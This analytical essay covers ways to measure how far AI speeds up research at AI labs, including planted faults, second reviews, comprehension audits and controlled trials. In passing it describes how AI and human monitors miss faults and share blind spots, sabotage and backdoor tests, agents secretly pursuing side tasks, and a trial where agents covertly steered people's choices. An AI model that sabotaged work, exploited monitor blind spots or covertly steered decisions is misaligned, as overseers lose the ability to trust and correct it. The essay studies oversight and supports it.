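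Outsiders cannot check much of METR's reasoning. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, to avoid helping other AI developers, according to Mowshowitz. METR was allowed to disclose the removal, and adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers must therefore rely on METR's judgement for the 80% figure and for its finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

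That finding suggests that judgement about which problems to work on was not a tight bottleneck, since faster execution doubled the pace. But METR looked at tasks with clear goals, where execution probably matters most and results are easiest to trust. Judgement may limit progress much more on problems whose solutions are hard to recognise.

Anthropic's own estimate was similar. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in August the company publicly described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the data in that version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

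The wording mattered because Anthropic uses thresholds to decide when automated R&D calls for more precautions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A doubled pace strongly supports the claim that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. It supports the claim that AI is replacing researchers more weakly, because people who choose every experiment can still work twice as fast with good tools. According to Anthropic's own index, people were still leading about three quarters of its R&D in August, when METR began its work.

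### What a correction rate adds

Neither METR's assessment nor Anthropic's index depends on corrections, so a forecaster who has both could reasonably ignore the correction rate when estimating how fast research is going. Corrections are more useful for working out why the pace has changed. METR's figure of 80% is a guess about causes. If corrections had fallen sharply in work on training and testing new models, with reviewers checking as carefully as before, AI would be a more likely cause of the acceleration. If they had fallen only in work on websites and internal tools, another cause would be more likely.

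Researchers can also use the correction rate to test the index. When Claude rates itself as having led a project, they can check the logs for how often a person redirected it. If it needed a new direction every few hours, it was not leading in any useful sense. It may have led the project if it worked for a week with a single correction, though the person could still have made the most important decision before the first session.

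Companies can update the rate every month and break it down by task, which is difficult with an eleven-week investigation. OpenAI's November figures already include such a breakdown. A lab could compare rates across tasks to find where its staff are still slowing the work, at least in the build and run phases.

Comparable correction rates from Anthropic and Google would be especially informative, because Anthropic appears to have doubled its pace while Google reported no significant change. If corrections had fallen much further at Anthropic, better agents might explain the difference. If they had fallen equally at both companies, the difference would have to come from some other part of research or from how each company measures its progress.

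## Measurements that would support the conclusion better

Even if two companies published comparable correction rates, one company's engineers might be reading the code more closely than the other's. To work out how many changes were faulty, a company also needs to know its catch rate, the share of faulty changes that its reviewers catch. It can estimate this by testing reviewers on faults it already knows about. Asking them wouldn't work, because they don't know what they missed.

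### Planting known faults

Suppose a company adds 40 harmless faults to agents' changes just before review, at most one per change, and keeps a private list of them. One fault might make a progress report omit its last line. If a reviewer approves a change with a planted fault, a program removes the fault before the change merges.

If reviewers catch 15 of the 40 planted faults, their catch rate is 37.5%. If they also correct 15 real faults per 100 changes, about 40 of those changes must have been faulty (15 ÷ 0.375), and reviewers missed 25 of them. If they catch 30 planted faults instead, the same 15 corrections imply only 20 faulty changes. The company can therefore tell weaker checking (Story B) from a better model (Story A). It still can't tell a better model from easier work (Story C), because reviewers catch 75% of faults in both cases.

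Forty planted faults are enough to detect a difference this large, because 15 catches are consistent with a true catch rate of 24–53% and 30 catches with a rate of 60–86%. To have a good chance of detecting a smaller fall, from 75% to 60%, the company would need to plant about 150 faults before the fall and another 150 after it.

Pistillo and colleagues point to two precedents in the United States. The Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray feeds and measures how often the screeners spot them. Clinical laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples, or face sanctions. Apollo has run a similar test on Anthropic's and OpenAI's automatic monitors by planting failures in real records of agents' work. But nobody has published such a test of the people who review what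 the monitors flag.

The estimate is accurate only if planted faults are as hard to catch as real ones. Suppose 40 changes in 100 are faulty and reviewers catch 15 of them, or 37.5%. If they catch 75% of the planted faults, the company will conclude that only 20 changes were faulty. It will then mistake weaker checking for a better model. Real faults may also become subtler with each new model while the planted ones stay the same. The company could plant copies of faults from its own records, but it would need both faults that reviewers caught, which are easier to catch than average, and faults they missed, which are harder.

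Planting faults can also help reviewers notice real ones, as extra targets did in Becker and colleagues' visual search experiment. The measured catch rate may then be higher than the rate for teams or months without planted faults. Pistillo and colleagues also expect such tests to overstate everyday detection, because people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. The problem should be smaller if the company spreads its 40 faults over several thousand changes.

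Pistillo and colleagues propose reporting the share of planted flaws that get past both AI monitors and people. This share is the right measure of the whole process, but it can hide a decline in human checking. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 20 of 40 planted flaws and people catch 10 of the remaining 20. A year later, a better AI reviewer catches 30 of 40, and people catch only 2 of the remaining 10. The share that gets past both has fallen from 25% to 20%, while the human catch rate has fallen from 50% to 20%. A company needs the human catch rate separately to interpret its count of human corrections.

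The AI reviewer's catch rate may not stay the same either. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an experiment in which one model had to flag agents that were pursuing a second task alongside their assigned one. Its accuracy depended on how strong it was relative to the agent. A company would therefore need to measure its reviewer's catch rate again whenever it adopted a stronger agent.

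Chan and colleagues suggest a more demanding version, in which a company instructs an AI system to sabotage experiments or insert backdoors and measures how often its safeguards catch these attempts. The company would have to build an isolated copy of its research environment to do this safely. It also couldn't learn much about ordinary mistakes from the results, because an honest but confused agent doesn't try to hide its faults as a saboteur does.

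### A second review of the same changes

A company can also ask a second person to check a random sample of changes, to estimate how many real faults its reviewers miss. This person must see the code as the agent submitted it, without the first reviewer's comments. Suppose the first reviewer finds 12 faults, the second finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The first reviewer found 6 of the second reviewer's 10, which suggests that the first reviewer catches about 60% of faults. If 12 faults are 60% of the total, there are about 20. The two reviewers found 16 different faults, so together they missed about 4.

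Ecologists call this method capture-recapture and use it to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They mark the fish from one catch, return them to the water and count how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. In general,

estimated total = *n*₁ · *n*₂ / *m*

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers that each reviewer finds and *m* is the number that both find. With counts as small as these, chance alone typically puts the estimate out by about three faults.

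The formula assumes that a fault one reviewer misses is no harder than average for the other to find. This is often false for code. Suppose the sample contains 20 more faults that neither reviewer could recognise, perhaps because both misunderstand how the training code manages memory. They still find 12 and 10 faults with 6 in common, so the estimate is still 20, although the true number is 40. The first reviewer's real catch rate is 30%, half the company's estimate of 60%.

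AI reviewers make this problem worse if they resemble each other. Two copies of one model might each find 12 faults, 11 of them the same. They would have found 13 different faults between them, and the formula would also estimate a total of about 13, so the company would conclude that its reviewers had found everything. Pistillo and colleagues warn that AI monitors may share blind spots with the agents they oversee, so a reviewer may miss the same faults that the agent failed to anticipate. A human expert paired with a model from another developer would probably give a better estimate.

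The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer concentrates on security and the other on speed, they might have only 2 faults in common, and the formula would give 60. False alarms also raise the estimate because they rarely appear on both lists, so somebody has to decide which objections were justified. When both reviewers look for the same things and somebody has checked their objections, shared blind spots are the main worry, so the company should treat the estimate as a minimum.

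Even a rough second review would distinguish Story A from Story B. Checking 200 changes at half an hour each would take 100 hours. The first review will have missed 10 faults if the model has improved, or 50 if checking has weakened. A second reviewer who catches 60% of the missed faults would find about 6 in the first case and 30 in the second.

### Review time and task difficulty

A correction rate would be easier to interpret if the company also reported how long people spent on review. If corrections halve while engineers still spend half an hour reviewing each change of similar length, weaker checking is a less likely explanation than if review time has fallen to five minutes. Chan and colleagues propose software that uses AI to classify what is on researchers' screens, with separate categories for directing agents, reviewing their output and debugging it. This would also let a company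 see whether engineers were avoiding corrections by spending longer on instructions.

Such software raises privacy concerns, and it cannot record the time someone spends thinking about a problem on the way home. Time is also a poor substitute for a catch rate. The students in Wen and colleagues' experiment spent slightly longer on each program after the model's training but caught fewer faults. Waiting time is even harder to interpret. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as reporting that Claude sessions are waiting for human input around 80% of the time, but the person could be reading the code, working with another agent or taking a break.

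A company can adjust for changes in the work by calculating what its correction rate would have been if the mix of tasks had stayed the same. In Story C, reviewers correct 7.5 of every 100 easy changes and 52.5 of every 100 hard ones, both before and after the mix shifts. The raw rate falls from 30 to 15 per 100, but weighting the two groups equally, as in the original mix, gives 30 in both years. In Story A, the adjusted rate falls from 30 to 15. The calculation takes almost no extra effort if the company already labels its tasks by difficulty, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, but it works only if the labels keep the same meaning over time.

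Timing people on the tasks is a more reliable way to set the difficulty, but it is expensive. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, programmers took about eight hours on one METR task, which involved speeding up a program for testing trading strategies. At four hours each, 100 tasks would take 400 hours of skilled work before any agent attempted them. An AI lab could save much of this time by reusing jobs its staff finished by hand before they had agents, provided the solutions had not ended up in a model's training data.

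The lab could also give the same 100 tasks to last year's agent and this year's, then shuffle the changes so that reviewers don't know which agent wrote each one. Suppose 40 of the old agent's changes are faulty and 20 of the new one's. Reviewers who catch 75% of the faulty changes would correct 30 of the old agent's and 15 of the new one's. Reviewers who catch half as many would correct 15 and 7 or 8. The new agent needs about half as many corrections in both cases, so the comparison works even if checking has weakened over the year. It fails if the new agent's faults are harder to see, so the lab would still want to plant faults or have a second person review a sample.

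### Faults by the age of the change

Companies can also record how many faults come to light in each month's changes after 30, 90 and 180 days, so that they compare changes of the same age. A company that makes many changes need not wait long for a result. Assuming faults surface as slowly as those that Patel and colleagues collected, it should find roughly 10 faults per 1,000 changes within 30 days if the model has improved, and roughly 50 if checking has weakened.

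Chan and colleagues propose a fuller version, which they call oversight effectiveness retrospectives. A company would take random samples of pull requests, analyses of experiments and logs of how agents monitored training runs. For each item, it would record whether a person had reviewed it, how much AI had helped with the review, what defects the item contained, how serious they were and when someone had found them. It could then compare defects in work that had received different levels of review.

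If closely reviewed changes have as many escaped defects as barely reviewed ones, review may be achieving little. The numbers could also be similar because people tend to review the riskiest changes most closely. The company could avoid this problem by choosing at random which changes get the closer review.

Including analyses of experiments is an advantage because bug reports rarely reveal silent errors in them. Such errors are also harder to define, since reasonable researchers can disagree about whether an unfair comparison is a defect or a matter of judgement. Chan and colleagues note that existing checks may find human mistakes more easily than AI mistakes, in which case the records would make AI's work look better than it is. They consider this measure the most laborious of the oversight measures they recommend to companies.

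### Trials that withhold AI or human steering

None of these methods measures how much AI speeds up research. A company could measure this by choosing at random which tasks its staff do without AI. In METR's second trial, developers left out tasks that they did not want to do without AI. To limit this problem, a company could draw tasks from its full list of planned work, although its staff might still put off the ones they had to do without AI.

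The result would be much better evidence than the staff survey that METR criticised in its review of Anthropic's February risk report. Redwood Research calls better internal measurement "hard but doable".

Even a perfect measurement of uplift would not be enough to determine how much faster AI was progressing, because estimates of the uplift needed to double the pace differ widely. Anthropic estimated that doubling it would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed, which Redwood Research interprets as making Anthropic's staff work about 40 times as fast. Redwood Research's own guess is about 5 times, and it understands a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to imply about 8. An uplift of 6 times would therefore more than double the pace by Redwood Research's guess, but fall far short of doubling it by Redwood Research's reading of Anthropic's estimate.

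A company could test whether agents still need correction by withholding human steering on a random half of tasks. On those tasks, an engineer would write the instructions and then leave the agent alone until it finished. Experts who did not know which tasks had been steered would judge all the results. Suppose they accepted 80% of the steered results and 50% of the others in January, then 80% and 75% in July. The agents would have come to need much less help, regardless of how often engineers chose to correct them. If the July rates were 55% and 50%, the gap would also have shrunk to five points, but because the steering had got worse.

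A trial like this measures what happens when people cannot correct the agent, which the correction rate does not. It needs more tasks as agents improve. Detecting the 30-point gap in January would take about 36 tasks in each group, and detecting the 5-point gap in July would take about 1,100. Engineers may also write longer instructions when they know they can't intervene, so the company would have to record the time they spend writing them. Few people would agree to leave an agent alone with an expensive training run, so the results would apply mainly to work where failure does little damage.

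Chan and colleagues suggest comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together on the same research tasks. If people mainly supervise and the joint team does best, human oversight is still improving the work. If people and AI divide the tasks instead, the comparison can show that people contribute something, but not that their oversight improves the work. People also vary more than AI models do, so a later trial with different participants might give a different result even if the AI had not changed.

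### Whether people can explain the work

Bodkin and colleagues point out that a count of interventions can't distinguish an engineer who has read and understood the code from one who keeps telling the agent to try again until the output looks right. They propose comprehension audits, which resemble a doctoral thesis defense.

An auditor picks a piece of work, such as a completed experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and studies it before notifying the team responsible. Soon after the team is notified, the auditor meets with them for perhaps 90 minutes. The team has to explain how the work was designed, what the code does, how it can fail and what the results mean. They can use AI to find and display files but not to answer questions. No one person has to understand everything, but every important aspect needs at least one person who understands it. The team doesn't have to explain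 model behavior that nobody in the field could explain.

If the team fails, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team can show that it understands the work. Repeated failures lead to wider restrictions. Bodkin and colleagues see these consequences as an advantage over Chan and colleagues' metrics, which have no agreed level at which a company should stop.

If the team could not adequately explain 10% of all contributions, 22 randomly chosen audits would have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure, since 1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90. At a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits would give a 99% chance. At 5%, reaching a 90% chance would take 45 audits. The audits would be good at detecting a problem but would give only a rough measure of how common it is. Even if teams passed all 22 audits, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 13%.

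A team can also pass an audit without checking changes carefully, because an engineer who understands a system thoroughly may still approve a change to it in ten seconds. Audits therefore give evidence about whether reviewers *could* catch faults, and planting faults helps test whether they do. Teams might also cram before the meeting, so Bodkin and colleagues want audits held at short notice and ask auditors to look for records made at the time of the work. They acknowledge that no company has tried the method and that the grading standards are immature.

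### Who chooses and approves the research

These measurements would mostly show that the code was good and that people were still checking it. To test whether AI is automating research (Premise 4), outsiders need to know who makes the decisions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* notes that OpenAI's researchers rarely used agents for high-level planning.

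Chan and colleagues propose adding a short survey to the approval process for major decisions, such as launching a training run. It would ask whether AI had proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change. They also propose that companies list what agents may do without human approval. Such a list is easy to keep up to date, but it doesn't show what happens in practice, because agents may never use some of their permissions and people may approve everything else without checking it.

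Staff numbers are easier to count but harder to interpret. A lab might need fewer researchers as AI takes over their work, or hire more because each one becomes more valuable while some work still needs people. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading their 14 metrics together.

Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report how far AI has automated each type of research task, and to flag any line of research in which AI leads every task. An average like Anthropic's index may not reveal such a line. Suppose AI leads 25% of the work in a lab with four equally large research projects. It might lead a quarter of the tasks in each project, or it might lead every task in one project while people lead the other three. Only in the second case could a project go from idea to result without a person leading any of it.

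They would also plant flawed proposals among the important decisions that a company reserves for people, and count how often people reject the flawed proposals. They cite a trial in which people chose, 86% of the time, the option that their AI agent had been secretly assigned to favour. The trial doesn't measure the agents' influence precisely, because we don't know how often people would have chosen those options anyway, but it is a good reason not to treat a person's signature as proof that they made the decision.

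Pistillo and colleagues' other main measure of review is how long people take to respond to behaviour that AI monitors flag. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. They calculate that if an incident produced 5,000 flags and people reviewed 50 a week, as at Anthropic, the backlog would take years to clear, though a company would presumably work faster in an emergency. This delay matters for safety, but it doesn't show how many ordinary faults reviewers catch.

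### Cost, secrecy and gaming

Most of these measurements would take little of an AI lab's staff time. Suppose planting 40 faults takes 40 hours a quarter, a second review of 200 changes takes 100 hours, and each of 22 audits takes 20 hours to prepare and occupies four people for 90 minutes. The audits then take about 570 hours, and the total is roughly 700 hours a quarter, or 0.15% of the working time of 1,000 technical staff. Trials without AI would take more time. If agents make people twice as fast, doing a random 2% of tasks by hand adds about 2% to the total time. The scarcest resource may be the time of the few experts who understand a system well enough to check it, since they already have the most code to review.

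Companies have a stronger case for keeping their research methods secret than for keeping their catch rates secret. A competitor might well learn something useful from the material that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment, but it is hard to see how knowing that Anthropic's reviewers had caught 60% of planted faults would help it train a better model. The figure could still be embarrassing, and details of which faults got through might help an attacker. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report sensitive measures privately to governments, which could publish industry averages. An average would protect the companies, but it could also hide one whose reviewers caught almost nothing.

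Outside evaluators offer another way around secrecy. METR, for example, could at least disclose whether its findings depended on redacted information. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, but this depends on the company's continued cooperation. Pistillo and colleagues report that a planned check on how much computing power the company devoted to safety was dropped partway through Anthropic's assessment. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena the full evidence. OpenAI itself argues that the public needs to understand how AI is driving research inside the leading labs, which is hard to reconcile with letting each company choose what to reveal.

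Any of these measures could become less reliable once a company is rewarded or restricted based on it. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a similar problem with pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed that labs agree not to pass certain levels of loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks to basing a limit on it. Pretraining loss does not depend on the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve problems, so a lab might stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable.

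A correction rate would be even easier to manipulate. An engineer who wants a lower one can stop objecting, give the agent easier tasks or fix its code without telling anyone. These changes can also happen without anyone intending to lower the rate. At the company that He and colleagues studied, human review became less common after management set a goal for merged pull requests.

A company could also manipulate the better measures by planting obvious faults, choosing lenient second reviewers, training its agents on the fixed tasks or recording bug fixes as new features. Outsiders could prevent some of this by designing the planted faults and choosing the samples. Reporting several measures together would also help, because cheating on one can worsen another. Approving everything lowers the correction rate, but it also lowers the catch rate on planted faults and lets more defects escape.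 Objecting to everything would catch every planted fault but raise the correction rate. The simplest way to make all three measures look good would be to write better code and check it properly, unless the company also controlled which faults to plant and which defects to count.

| Measurement | What it separates | Main weakness | Does any lab publish it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults | Better code from weaker checking | Real faults may be harder to see | No, for human reviewers |
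| Independent second review | Better code from weaker checking | Shared blind spots hide faults | None known |
| Review time | Steady checking from hurried approval | Time spent is not attention paid | None known |
| Corrections at fixed task difficulty | Better agents from easier work | Difficulty labels can drift | Partly: Anthropic and OpenAI publish success rates by difficulty |
| Escaped defects by age of change | Better code from weaker checking | Silent errors may never surface | None known |
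| Random trials without AI | AI's effect on productivity from other causes | People avoid tasks they may have to do by hand | None known, though METR has published trials with outside developers |
| Random trials without steering | Help that agents no longer need from help that people stopped giving | Small differences need many tasks | None known |
| Comprehension audits | Reviewers who understand the work from those who don't | People who understand code may still not check it | No |
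| AI's role in each research task | Automated coding from automated research | Ratings are subjective and averages hide fully automated projects | Partly: Anthropic publishes overall shares |
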